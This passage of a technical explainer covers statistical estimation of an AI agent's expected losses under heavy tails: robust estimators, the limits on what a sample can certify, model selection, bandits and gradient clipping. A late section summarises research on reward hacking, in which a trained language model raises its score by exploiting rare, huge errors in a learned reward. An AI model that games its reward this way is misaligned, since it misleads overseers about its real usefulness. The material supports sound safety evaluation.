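Even then, more data cannot reduce the error below a certain level. Suppose 1 percent of actions cause a loss of 10σ and the rest cause none. An adversary who can change 1 percent of the records can delete these losses or add false ones. The records can then look the same whether or not the losses occurred, although the expected loss differs by about 0.1σ. Gupta and colleagues give the best possible error for a single mean as about σ√(2c), which is 0.14σ for c = 1 percent.

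*Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) proves that any estimator that makes no random choices and withstands adversarial corruption of the data also has a small error with high probability on heavy-tailed data. Handling corruption and handling heavy tails both require limiting the influence of a few extreme records, whether those records are typing errors or real disasters.

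## What robust estimates miss and what no sample can certify

If the extreme losses in a sample are real and account for most of the expected loss, a robust estimate leaves most of that loss out. The two-valued example lets us calculate how much.

### The estimators on the two-valued example

Suppose the experts review 10,000 actions in this example, where the expected loss is about 101 and σ is about 10,000. On average, the reviewed actions include one catastrophe. The probability of no catastrophes is 37 percent, the probability of one is 37 percent, and the probability of two is 18 percent.

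At δ = 0.01, median-of-means uses ⌈8 log 100⌉ = 37 blocks of about 270 actions. The median rises above 1 only if at least 19 blocks contain a catastrophe, and the chance of 19 catastrophes in the whole review is about 3 in a billion billion. The estimate is therefore 1, which is too low by 100. This does not contradict the guarantee, which allows an error of

σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n) = 10,000 × √(32 × 4.61/10,000) ≈ 1,210.

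The guarantee is correct, but an error limit of 1,210 is of little use when the expected loss is 101.

A much larger review would help. Half of the blocks contain a catastrophe when (1 − p)^m = 1/2, which gives a block size m of about 6,930. With 37 blocks, the review would cover about 256,000 actions. Around that size the estimate jumps from 1 to about 145, because one catastrophe adds 1,000,000/6,930 to the average of its block. The guarantee does not rule out an estimate of 1 until the review covers about 1.5 million actions.

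At this δ, the trimmed mean removes the six largest and six smallest losses, so it also returns 1 unless the review contains at least seven catastrophes, which happens about once in 12,000 reviews. Truncation changes only losses above √(Bn/log(1/δ)), or about 466,000, where B = 100,000,000 is the second moment. If the analyst replaces those losses with zero, the estimate is again 1. If the analyst replaces them with 466,000, a single catastrophe raises the estimate to 48.

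Catoni's estimator does better, provided that the analyst knows σ. With δ = 0.01 for each direction of error, the scale is

s = √(2 log(1/δ)/(nσ²)) ≈ 0.00000303.

Suppose the review contains one catastrophe. The 9,999 ordinary losses lie so close to the estimate y that ψ hardly changes them, and together they contribute −9,999 × s(y − 1). The catastrophe contributes ψ(3.03) = log(1 + 3.03 + 3.03²/2) ≈ 2.16. The two contributions cancel when

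y = 1 + 2.16/(9,999 × 0.00000303) ≈ 72.

The table gives the estimates for the three most likely reviews.

| Estimator | No catastrophe | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average | 1 | 101 | 201 |
| Median-of-means | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truncation, large losses replaced by zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truncation, large losses capped | 1 | 48 | 94 |
| Catoni's estimator, true σ | 1 | 72 | 143 |

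The sample average and median-of-means have the same root-mean-square error here, 100. But the sample average is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, while median-of-means is almost always too low. If a hundred companies with the same kind of agent combined their reviews, their sample averages would average 101, give or take 10, but their median-of-means estimates would still average 1.

Catoni's estimate of 72 depends on the analyst's value for σ. Suppose the analyst has only seen losses of a few dollars and sets σ at 10. The scale is then a thousand times larger, the catastrophe contributes ψ(3,030) ≈ 15.3, and the estimate is 1 + 15.3/30.3, or about 1.5. The error bound shrinks as well, because it is proportional to the assumed σ:

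| Assumed σ | Estimate after one catastrophe | Stated error bound | Interval contains 101? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 | no |
| 100 | 4.5 | 3 | no |
| 1,000 | 21 | 30 | no |
| 10,000 (true value) | 72 | 304 | yes |
| 100,000 | 100 | 3,040 | yes |

With σ set at 10, the analyst would report an expected loss between 1.2 and 1.8 dollars, even though the record includes a million-dollar loss.

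The analyst therefore has to choose a scale that reflects the catastrophe before looking at the data. In this example σ is almost exactly the loss from the catastrophe times the square root of its probability, or 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000. Knowing that number requires a good idea of how bad the worst errors are and how often they occur. An analyst who estimates it from the sample gets it right only by luck, since the sample standard deviation is about 10,000 in a review with exactly one catastrophe but zero in a review with none.

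### A limit on every estimator

Lugosi and Mendelson prove that no estimator can do much better with the same data, using two distributions that often produce the same record. Under the first, the outcome is a loss of c with probability p and otherwise zero. The second replaces the loss with a gain of the same size. The expected losses are pc and −pc, and the variances are equal.

If all n draws are zero, the record contains nothing that distinguishes the two distributions. The estimator has to return the same number in both cases, and any number is at least pc away from one of the two means. Now choose p so that all n draws are zero with probability 2δ. This requires (1 − p)^n = 2δ, so p is about log(1/(2δ))/n. Under at least one of the two distributions, the estimator is then off by pc or more with probability at least δ. (The factor of 2 allows for estimators that make random choices.)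 Since σ² = c²p(1 − p), the error pc is at least σ√p, or about

σ√(log(1/(2δ))/n).

For the company's review, with σ = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this limit is 198. The distribution behind it closely resembles the two-valued example. It has a loss of about 500,000 that occurs on average four times in 10,000 actions, and 2 percent of reviews miss it. The hardest case for an estimator is therefore a loss just rare enough that the sample has a small but relevant chance of lacking it. If gains are impossible, the second distribution can be one without any catastrophe, which halves the limit to 99. Normal distributions give a higher limit of 258, but for reasons unrelated to samples that miss losses.

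Catoni's estimator guarantees an error below 326 at the same total failure probability, so a better method could improve the guarantee only slightly. For a much smaller error bound, the company has to collect more data or bring in other information. Even the weaker limit of 198 implies that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the expected loss until the review covers about 38,000 actions.

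### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

These limits require a value for σ. Without one, or some substitute for σ, the sample gives no upper limit on the expected loss.

Suppose a quantity can take arbitrarily large positive and negative values, and a method produces a confidence set that contains its true mean with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution with a finite mean. Then, whatever distribution the data come from, the set also contains each other number with probability at least 1 − δ, so it gives no information about where the mean is. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) state this version of the result in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the original in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*.

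Their proof takes only a few lines, and it works just as well for an upper limit U on the expected value of a loss that is never negative. Take any distribution with mean μ, and any number y above μ. In a tiny fraction p of cases, replace the loss by an enormous one of size c, chosen so that

(1 − p)μ + pc = y.

The new distribution has mean y, so a valid U must be at least y with probability 1 − δ when the data come from that distribution. But a sample of n cases contains a replaced loss with probability at most np, and in all other samples the new distribution yields the same data as the old one. So under the old distribution, the probability that U is at least y is at least 1 − δ − np. A larger c allows a smaller p, so np can be as close to zero as we like. Since y was arbitrary, U must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ.

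If every action costs 1 dollar, the expected loss is 1 dollar. An error that costs 10 quadrillion dollars and occurs once in 10 billion actions raises the expected loss to about 1 million dollars, but only one in a million reviews of 10,000 actions each would contain that error.

An analyst who always reports a finite upper limit can fall far short of the intended confidence. As y grows, U exceeds it less and less often, so for some distributions the limit is almost always too low. According to Chen's *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (2023), the 1956 theorem also implies that a sample gives no valid upper limit on the variance or on the expected error of any estimator of the mean. The company therefore can't make up for the missing σ by estimating it from the same review.

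Standard intervals are finite because they meet a weaker requirement. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, contrast bootstrap intervals and normal approximations with methods that must be valid for every distribution and sample size. Standard intervals can therefore contain the true mean much less often than their stated confidence level. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, simulated a system with a large reward that occurs about once in 1,000 runs. With 500 runs, the usual 95 percent interval contained the true mean only 39 percent of the time, which is also the probability that 500 runs include the large reward at all. In the company's review of 10,000 actions, the same interval would contain the true expected loss about 63 percent of the time.

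The construction uses a loss of 10 quadrillion dollars, which exceeds the world's wealth, and it fails if losses have a known ceiling. If the review contains no catastrophe, the rule of three, adjusted to 99 percent confidence, puts the probability of one below 4.6 in 10,000. The expected loss is then below about 461 dollars with a ceiling of a million dollars, and below about 460,000 dollars with a ceiling of a billion. The bound therefore still depends on the ceiling, which did not come from the sample.

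A limit on a moment can replace the ceiling. If the second moment is at most B, an unseen loss of size c and probability p satisfies pc² ≤ B, so it adds at most √(Bp) to the expected loss. With B = 100,000,000 and p = 4.6 in 10,000, that is about 215 dollars. The analyst needs a specific number for B. Assuming only that the moment is finite doesn't rule out the construction, which adds a single possible value and so leaves every finite moment finite.

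The sample alone can limit the probability of a catastrophe, but not how much harm it would do. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) study such limits for many kinds of event at once in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*. If the company lists 50 kinds of catastrophe in advance and some are missing from the review, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every missing kind has a probability below log(50/δ)/n. For δ = 0.01 and 10,000 actions, this limit is 8.5 in 10,000, compared with 4.6 in 10,000 for a single kind. Counting only the missing kinds would make the limit too low, because the data determined which kinds to count. If the number of possible kinds is unlimited, no limit fixed in advance is valid, but Colombi and colleagues derive one from the observed frequencies under a mild condition.

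### Lower limits

The construction can only raise the mean. Lowering it substantially without changing most samples would require rare, enormous gains, which are impossible when losses are never negative. A sample therefore gives valid lower limits on the expected loss without any assumption about the tail.

By Markov's inequality, the sample average exceeds 1/δ times the expected loss with probability at most δ, so δ times the sample average is a valid lower limit on the expected loss. *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (2026) improves on this slightly by using the fact that, for small δ, a sum of n such losses is most likely to reach a high level when each loss is either zero or that level. The resulting lower limit is the sum of the losses times 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n).

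Every loss in the two-valued example is at least 1 dollar, so we can apply this formula to the part of each loss above 1. After one catastrophe in 10,000 actions, those parts add up to 999,999. Multiplying by 0.000001005 gives about 1, and adding back the 1 dollar shows that the expected loss is at least 2 dollars with 99 percent confidence. This bound is far below the sample average of 101, which is exactly right, because a single catastrophe is weak evidence about how often catastrophes occur.

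The formula wastes most of the information in less extreme data. Budde and colleagues propose setting the largest √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) share of the losses to zero before averaging. For 10,000 actions and δ = 0.01, these are the 163 largest losses. With Pareto losses, the resulting lower limit is typically about 1.40 for a true mean of 1.5 (α = 3) and about 2.2 for a true mean of 3 (α = 1.5). It approaches the true mean as the sample grows, as long as that mean is finite. The calculation is close to trimming at the top, but its downward bias is intentional because it is used as a lower limit instead of an estimate.

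Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, prove the validity of a more powerful method, which one can describe as a series of bets. To test the claim that the expected loss is at most m, start with a stake of 1 dollar and choose a number t between 0 and 1. After each action with loss X, multiply the stake by

1 − t + tX/m.

If the claim is true, each factor is at most 1 on average, and so is the final stake. By Markov's inequality, the stake then reaches 100 dollars with probability at most 1 percent. A final stake of 100 dollars or more is therefore good evidence against the claim. This argument requires fixing t in advance, but Zhu and Duchi show that the test remains valid even if the analyst picks the most profitable t after seeing all the losses, confirming a 2003 conjecture by other statisticians.

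The lower limit is the smallest m that the test does not reject. For a typical review of 10,000 Pareto losses with α = 3, it is about 1.47. After a single catastrophe in the two-valued example, it is 1.37 dollars, below the 2 dollars from the simpler formula. This kind of loss is the simpler formula's worst case.

Zhu and Duchi suggest using such methods to certify that average revenue exceeds a launch threshold, or that average spending stays within a budget. Lower limits on the average are enough to certify revenue, but unless spending has a known ceiling, they can only show that it is over budget. Likewise, a review of the company's agent may establish that the expected harm is unacceptably high, but it needs outside information to establish that the harm is acceptably low.

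### Guarantees against optimism

The guarantees for median-of-means, Catoni's estimator and the trimmed mean limit the distance between the estimate and the mean. An estimate 100 dollars too low counts the same as one 100 dollars too high. But a company that underestimates the expected harm may give a dangerous agent access to its payment account, whereas one that overestimates it loses some convenience or pays for extra safeguards.

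Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, criticize the usual guarantees for this symmetry. They consider gains such as revenue, which are never negative but may be heavy-tailed. They seek an estimate of the mean gain that is too high with only a small probability δ, and otherwise no more pessimistic than necessary.

The method starts with the distribution that fits the record best, which gives each of the n observations probability 1/n. It then includes every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from this one is at most log(1/δ)/n. The divergence is the average, over the observations, of the logarithm of the ratio of 1/n to the probability that the other distribution gives to that observation. The limit means that the other distribution must make the record at least δ times as likely as the best-fitting one does. The estimate is the smallest mean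 among these distributions.

Van Parys and Zwart prove that this choice is optimal in large samples when δ shrinks as the sample grows. Any other estimator that is equally safe for all distributions of gains is at least as pessimistic as their estimator with a slightly larger δ. Their estimator also underestimates the mean by a fixed amount about as rarely as the sample average does.

Van Parys and Zwart's estimate equals the lower limit from Zhu and Duchi's test, although the two papers derive it differently. This matters for moderate samples because Van Parys and Zwart's own bound on the probability of an overestimate is δ times a factor that grows with n. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the factor is about 123, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Zhu and Duchi's theorem removes the factor and limits the probability to δ.

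Simpler cautious estimates perform worse. For Pareto gains with α = 3, subtracting a fixed margin of 0.096 from the average of 10,000 gains still gives an estimate above the true mean about once in 90,000 samples, because one gain of about 960 is enough to cancel the margin. Van Parys and Zwart's method with the same typical margin overshoots less than once in 10⁴⁷ samples. Another approach subtracts a multiple of the sample standard deviation, but a very large gain can then lower the estimate. At δ = 0.01, a gain large enough to raise the sample average by 1 also raises the amount subtracted by about 3.

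These results depend on the quantity being a gain. A cautious estimate of a mean gain gives less weight to rare, very large observations, but giving less weight to rare, very large harms makes the estimate more optimistic. The cautious counterpart for harms would be the largest mean among the distributions that make the record at least δ times as likely as the best-fitting distribution does. Some of these distributions give a probability of about log(1/δ)/n to a loss that is not in the record, and that loss can be any size. The largest mean is therefore infinite, as the Bahadur–Savage theorem implies.

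The method also works for harms with a known ceiling, because the ceiling minus the loss is a gain that is never negative. Suppose the company knows that no error can cost more than a million dollars. After a review of 10,000 actions with one catastrophe, the lower limit on the average loss is 1.37 dollars and the upper limit is 765 dollars, each with 99 percent confidence. This interval is not very informative, but it represents the evidence more accurately than a robust estimate of 1 dollar.

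For losses heavy-tailed in both directions, Van Parys and Zwart expect that one would need at least a finite moment of order above 1. An upper limit valid at a given sample size also requires a numerical bound on that moment.

Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, construct confidence intervals that are valid at every sample size, given an assumed limit on any central moment of order above 2. As the data accumulate, the intervals become as narrow as the usual normal ones, even if the assumed limit was far too high. The width depends on the observed variation, but also includes correction terms based on the assumed limit, so it does not shrink to zero when all the observed losses are equal. In simulations of a version for light-tailed data, with 1,000 observations, the intervals were 23 percent narrower than the standard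 ones when the true standard deviation was half the assumed limit, and 37 percent narrower when it was a quarter.

So an analyst can set the limit high with little harm, but setting it too low invalidates the interval. In the two-valued example, the third central moment is about 10¹⁴, and hardly anyone would set the limit that high after seeing only losses of 1 dollar.

### Errors and signals among extreme values

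Robust estimators are appropriate when the extreme values are not part of the quantity of interest. When a misplaced decimal point turns 3 dollars into 300, an estimate that ignores the entry is closer to the truth. Robust estimators also suit measurement noise that is as likely to be positive as negative, since such noise does not change the mean.

Colombi and colleagues describe how errors in copying and sequencing DNA cause biological surveys to record many false species, each appearing only a few times. Their rules for when to stop sampling, which test whether a survey has found every species above a certain frequency, remain reliable when the data contain these false species. Ignoring rare records does little damage there because the question is about common species, but a very rare event can make up most of the expected harm.

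The shape of the data alone cannot settle whether an extreme value is real. A false entry of a million dollars and a true one have the same effect on every estimator. The company has to look at how the record came about:

- An independent source, such as a bank statement, a server log or an invoice, may confirm the amount. This is the most direct evidence.
- Recording errors often leave a recognizable pattern. A missing decimal point multiplies an amount by 100, so it cannot turn an ordinary loss of 1 dollar into a million.
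- The agent may lack the access needed to cause the loss. If its payment account has a limit of 10,000 dollars and it can reach nothing else of value, a recorded payment of a million is probably an error.
- The company can replay the action in a test environment. If the agent deletes the copy of the database again, the loss is real. If it doesn't, the question stays open, because the agent may behave differently from one run to the next.

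These checks are feasible because they concern only a few records, such as the six largest losses that the trimmed mean removes at δ = 0.01. The French researchers who studied cybercrime complaints were able to check 1,100. Once the company knows the true amount, it can correct the entry, which is better than trimming because it also keeps the real losses. A large gap between the sample average and a robust estimate suggests that such checks are worthwhile.

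Sometimes an investigation can't settle whether a recorded loss is real. Suppose a review of 10,000 actions contains one entry of a million dollars, and after investigating, the company believes there is a 10 percent chance that it is real. The entry then adds 0.1 × 1,000,000/10,000 = 10 dollars to the estimated loss per action, ten times as much as all the ordinary losses combined. Median-of-means would leave it out. Discarding a record that is 90 percent likely to be false is sensible for a typical measurement, but when the record may be a catastrophe, the 10 percent chance that it is real can account for most of the estimated loss.

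## Choosing and training models on heavy-tailed losses

People often estimate expected losses to choose between models. Suppose the company can use either of two agents. Model A asks a person to confirm every risky step, and it always costs 2 dollars per action. Model B skips the confirmation, and its losses follow the two-valued example, which is 1 dollar almost always and a million dollars once in 10,000 actions. Model B's expected loss is about 101 dollars per action, roughly 50 times model A's.

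The experts review 10,000 actions by each model, and the company picks the model with the lower estimate. With probability 0.37, model B's record contains no catastrophe, so its sample average is 1 dollar and the company wrongly picks it. A single catastrophe raises the average to 101 dollars, and the company picks model A.

Median-of-means and the trimmed mean lead to the wrong choice almost every time, because they return 1 dollar for model B even when its record contains a catastrophe. Catoni's estimator leads to the same choices as the plain average if the analyst knows σ, but if the analyst sets σ at 10, the company picks model B even after one catastrophe.

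The plain average also improves faster with more data. After 46,000 actions, it leads to the wrong choice 1 percent of the time. After 256,000, it is wrong about once in 130 billion reviews, while median-of-means with 37 blocks is still wrong about half the time.

### How selection favours hidden catastrophes

Comparing more models makes the problem worse. Suppose the company compares model A with ten versions of model B, whose catastrophes occur on different inputs. The chance that at least one version has a clean record is 1 − 0.63¹⁰, or 99 percent. That version has an average of 1 dollar, so the company picks it over model A. (If all ten versions failed on the same inputs, the chance would still be 37 percent.)

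A clean record is some evidence of safety. If half of a large set of candidates are like model A and half are like model B, only 27 percent of those with clean records are like model B. But the company picks the candidate with the lowest average loss, and candidates like model B with clean records average a dollar less than those like model A, so it picks one like model B. This can happen whenever a precaution adds to the loss on ordinary actions and the sample doesn't include the harm it prevents.

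Heavy-tailed losses can also make the worse model look better, even without a separate catastrophe. Suppose one model's losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and an expected loss of 11, while another model has a loss of 8 on every action. In more than a third of reviews of 10,000 actions, the first model's average loss would be near 6, so it would look better than the second even though its expected loss is higher.

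Training makes this kind of selection among an enormous number of candidates, since every setting of a network's parameters is a candidate. Testing the selected model on fresh data removes the advantage it gained from being selected. But a test of 10,000 actions still misses model B's catastrophe 37 percent of the time.

### Minimizing a robust estimate

One way to make training less sensitive to extreme losses is to compute a robust estimate for each candidate and choose the candidate with the lowest. Brownlees and colleagues do this with Catoni's estimator, assuming that the variance of every candidate's loss is at most a known number v. With N candidates, log(1/δ) in Catoni's bound becomes log(N/δ). For large n, every estimate is then within about

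√(2v log(N/δ)/n)

of the candidate's expected loss, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The chosen candidate's expected loss is at most twice this amount above the best one's.

For 1,000 candidates and a total failure probability of 0.05, the error bound is about 4.6√(v/n), compared with 141√(v/n) from Chebyshev's inequality for plain averages. The smaller bound is still too loose to solve the company's problem. With two models, 10,000 actions and v of about 100 million, it guarantees only that the chosen model is at most 592 dollars per action worse than the best. Model B is 99 dollars worse, so the review would have to cover about 360,000 actions before the guarantee excluded it.

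Most training methods choose from infinitely many candidates, so a bound that depends on log(N/δ) is useless for them. Brownlees and colleagues instead approximate the class of candidates by a series of increasingly fine finite sets. Their main bound has a term of 12√(2v log(1/δ)/n), plus terms that grow with the variety of candidates. The bound holds only if there is a limit on how much the losses of any two candidates can differ on the same case.

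Regression with absolute error can meet this condition even when outcomes are heavy-tailed. Suppose all candidates predict repair costs between 0 and 1,000 dollars, and one repair costs a million. Every candidate has an enormous loss on that case, but the losses of any two differ by at most 1,000 dollars. Reducing the weight of the case therefore hardly affects which candidate looks best. In contrast, the losses of models A and B differ by 999,998 dollars on a single catastrophe, and that difference is the reason to prefer model A.

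For squared error, Brownlees and colleagues prove a different bound, which needs a known limit on the fourth moment of the outcome. They also simulated linear regression with five explanatory variables and Pareto noise shifted to have mean zero. The table gives the percentage by which ordinary least squares exceeded the Catoni version in excess loss, which is the expected loss above the best possible.

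| Tail index of the noise | 100 cases | 500 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 441 | 223 | 143 |
| 3.01 | 178 | 53 | 64 |
| 4.01 | 44 | 16 | 16 |
| 6.01 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The largest gains occur where the fourth moment is infinite, so the theorem does not cover them. They are still good evidence that robust training helps when the extreme values come from noise that no candidate could have predicted. No candidate in the simulation causes extreme losses itself.

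### Fitting in groups

In *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails*, Hsu and Sabato (2013) extend median-of-means from single numbers to parameter vectors. They split the sample into groups, fit a vector to each, and keep the vector whose median distance to the others is smallest.

To see why this works, suppose more than half of the vectors lie within a distance r of the best one. Any two of these are at most 2r apart, so the smallest median distance is at most 2r. At least half of the vectors therefore lie within 2r of the chosen one. This half must include a vector within r of the best one, so the chosen vector is within 3r of the best one.

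For least squares with d parameters, Hsu and Sabato show that the expected loss is at most

1 + C × d log(1/δ)/n

times the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant. They need finite moments of order slightly above 4 for the explanatory variables and a similar fourth-moment condition on the errors, but neither has to be bounded. Their more general theorem requires the average loss to curve upwards in every direction around its minimum. Neural networks generally violate this, and two networks with very different parameters can behave alike. For such cases Hsu and Sabato suggest taking the median of the fitted models' predictions.

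Their simulations showed improvements on heavy-tailed data, but they concede that large constants limit the practical gain to cases where δ is very small. The majority rule has the same weakness as median-of-means. A catastrophe that appears in one group out of 37 affects only that group's fit, which the procedure will probably discard as an outlier.

Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*, keep the ordinary median-of-means estimate and prove that it can be accurate for all candidates at once. They assume that the expected value of |X − μ|^(1+ε) is at most v for every candidate, with ε between 0 and 1. Let N be the number of representative candidates needed to approximate the class. An error of at most η for every candidate then takes a sample of order

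(v/η^(1+ε))^(1/ε) × (log N + log(1/δ)).

This is the requirement for a single mean with log N added. The proof compares the real sample with an imaginary second sample from the same distribution. If the estimate fails for some candidate, at least half of that candidate's blocks are wrong in the real sample, while very few are likely to be wrong in the second. Such an imbalance is exponentially unlikely because the distributions are the same. The theorem also allows the approximation to fail in about 0.3 percent of the blocks, so it covers some classes whose losses differ without limit, including linear regression with any continuous loss and bounded weights.

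The theorem's constants are far too large for it to be used in a real review. Even with finite variance, it requires at least 7,002 blocks. Getting the error down to one standard deviation takes about 700 million cases, compared with about 150 for a single mean at δ = 0.01. Høgsgaard and Paudice say they did not try to reduce the constants, so the real requirement may be much lower.

Oliveira and Resende (2023), in *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression*, prove a similar result for the trimmed mean. In their experiments with synthetic data, trimmed regression often did better than both least squares and median-of-means methods.

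### Learning from one decision to the next

Some systems learn while they act. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses among N options, and its regret is its expected total loss minus that of the best single option. Suppose the expected value of |X|^(1+ε) is at most B for every option. If the learner sees only the outcome of its own choice, the problem is called a bandit problem, and the best achievable worst-case regret is of order

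(BT)^(1/(1+ε)) × N^(ε/(1+ε)).

Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023), in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, trace this rate to the work that introduced heavy-tailed bandits, which replaced plain averages with median-of-means, truncation and Catoni's estimator. With finite variance, regret grows like √T. In general, regret per round shrinks like T^(−ε/(1+ε)), as does the error in estimating a single mean.

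In the problem called prediction with expert advice, the learner sees the losses of all N options after every round. The October 2026 paper *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* shows that the best rate is then

(BT)^(1/(1+ε)) × (log N)^(ε/(1+ε)).

With 1,000 options and finite variance, the factor that depends on N falls from about 32 to 2.6.

The paper's algorithm reaches this rate without knowing ε or B. It divides its weight among the options, adjusts the split over time, and keeps a running scale s for each option. When an option's loss differs by x from the algorithm's own, s grows in proportion to the smaller of x²/s and |x|, so small differences count quadratically and extreme ones linearly. The smaller of the two is never more than |x|^(1+ε)/s^ε, whatever ε is, which is why the algorithm does not need to know ε. The algorithm discards differences that exceed the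 updated scale.

In the two-model example, this learner would soon favour model B, because model B has lower losses on ordinary actions. The first catastrophe would hardly count against model B directly, but it would raise the scale so much that the learner would return to nearly equal proportions of the two models. Later catastrophes would then count more fully.

No learner can avoid a delay of this kind. In the paper's hardest case, one option never causes a loss and all the others cause rare, large losses. The learner can rule out an option only after it causes a loss, because dangerous options also go most rounds without one. If there are 1,000 options and each dangerous one fails once in 10,000 rounds, it takes about 69,000 rounds before only one dangerous option is likely to remain without a loss.

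*Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* proves that a bandit learner who doesn't know B has to trade good worst-case performance against good performance on easy problems. If regret must grow at the same rate in both cases, the best possible regret over T rounds under finite variance is of order T^(2/3) instead of √T. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. Regret is higher because the learner has to keep trying options with mostly poor results, in case one of them has a rare, enormous gain.

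Harms are an exception because they contain no such gains. Genalti and colleagues show that a learner can nearly match the known-tail rate if, for the best option, outcomes beyond any given size do not average out to a gain. Losses that are never negative always meet this condition. The result fits the earlier finding that a sample gives valid lower limits on expected harm without any assumption about the tail, since such a learner tries the option whose expected harm could plausibly be lowest. The guarantee has an extra term that becomes large if nearly all outcomes are exactly zero.

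But low regret does not make this way of learning safe. A bandit learner discovers that an option can wipe the customer database by choosing that option and wiping the database, and regret includes this loss with the others incurred during learning.

### Gradient clipping

Engineers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of cases. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the algorithm moves the parameters a little the opposite way. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold λ to length λ without changing its direction, which limits how far any one batch can move the parameters.

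*Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* (2024) explains why clipping can be necessary. The standard bound on progress per step contains the expected squared length of the gradient noise. If the noise has infinite variance, that term is infinite, and training may fail to converge. Clipping the gradients makes the term finite. Dividing each gradient by its length is an alternative, and the paper proves that a version of this method converges at the optimal rate.

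*Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026) shows that training with clipped gradients converges with high probability if the noise has a finite moment of some order between 1 and 2. The guarantee depends only logarithmically on 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. In *On the Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped Gradient Methods*, Liu (2026) proves the first optimal rates of this kind for the final parameters in convex problems, rather than for the average of the parameters over all steps. This is closer to practice, since engineers usually keep the final parameters.

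Like any truncation, clipping introduces a bias. *High-probability convergence of adaptive, proximal, and clipped Adam-type methods* (2026) bounds this bias for noise with a finite moment of order above 2. If the fourth moment is finite, the bias is at most of order 1/λ³, where λ is the clipping threshold, so doubling the threshold reduces the bound eightfold. Theorists often let the threshold grow with the planned number of steps to balance bias against random error, as *High-Probability Convergence of Clipped SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise and (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2025) notes. Engineers often keep it constant.

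Clipping with a constant threshold can leave a permanent error. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) proves this for an example in which the noise is usually small and negative but occasionally large and positive. Clipping reduces only the large values, so the noise no longer averages to zero, and training settles at the wrong point. Averaging the parameters over many steps does not help, because the average converges to the same point.

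The two-valued example shows how large this error can be. Suppose a model has a single parameter y, its prediction of the loss, and training minimizes half the squared error. The gradient for a loss X is y − X. Without clipping, the average gradient is zero when y is the expected loss, 101. With a threshold of 100, each catastrophe contributes −100 instead of about −1,000,000, and training settles where

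0.9999 × (y − 1) − 0.0001 × 100 = 0,

which gives y ≈ 1.01. A threshold of 10,000 gives only 2. The model sees as many catastrophes as it would without clipping, but it learns almost nothing about their cost.

Clipping does not always help, even with ordinary training noise. *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2025) compared plain and clipped training on a simple convex problem, using an untuned clipping threshold of t^(α−1) at step t. Clipping reduced the variation at every noise level. At α = 1.6, clipped training overtook plain training after about 400 steps. At α = 1.2, where the tail was heaviest, plain training did much better. The threshold there was only about 2.5 after 100 steps, so clipped training moved very slowly. This choice of threshold probably explains the result, which does not show that clipping is worse for very heavy tails in general.

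### Heavy-tailed errors in a learned reward

Extreme errors in the training target cause a different problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers fit a reward model to human judgments and then train a language model to score highly on it. They usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, to stop the language model from producing outputs where the reward is unreliable.

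*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. The trained model can raise its average reward by producing outputs with enormous false rewards, so rarely that the divergence stays tiny. Suppose rewards above t have probability t^(−2) under the original model. Raising the probability of a reward above a million from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a divergence of only about 0.00015. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, adding 10 would require a divergence of at least 7.6.

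The average reward can therefore grow without limit while the outputs are no more useful than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues note that training won't necessarily produce such models, because they are only one family of high-scoring solutions. They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found the rewards mostly consistent with light tails. Results from two small models are weak evidence about the rewards that developers use in 2026, especially rewards that don't come from a learned model.

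Capping the reward prevents the failure. A cap is appropriate here because the extreme values are errors, but capping real harms would hide the damage that training is supposed to reduce.

### Optimizing against an extreme risk

An objective must include a term for rare catastrophes to account for them. In *Safe Start*, Lam and Meesena (2026) minimize an average loss plus a heavily weighted extreme-risk term, such as the probability of a catastrophe. They assume that the analyst can simulate the system and sample rare events more often than they occur.

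Gradient descent can fail even then, because the risk term is far steeper at dangerous decisions than at safe ones. In one of their examples, the algorithm searches for a level that a normally distributed quantity very rarely exceeds. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.0001, it jumps past the answer to about 5.4. Past the answer, the slope is at most 1, so moving back one unit takes at least 10,000 steps. A step size ten times smaller makes slow progress from the start, and one ten times larger overshoots completely.

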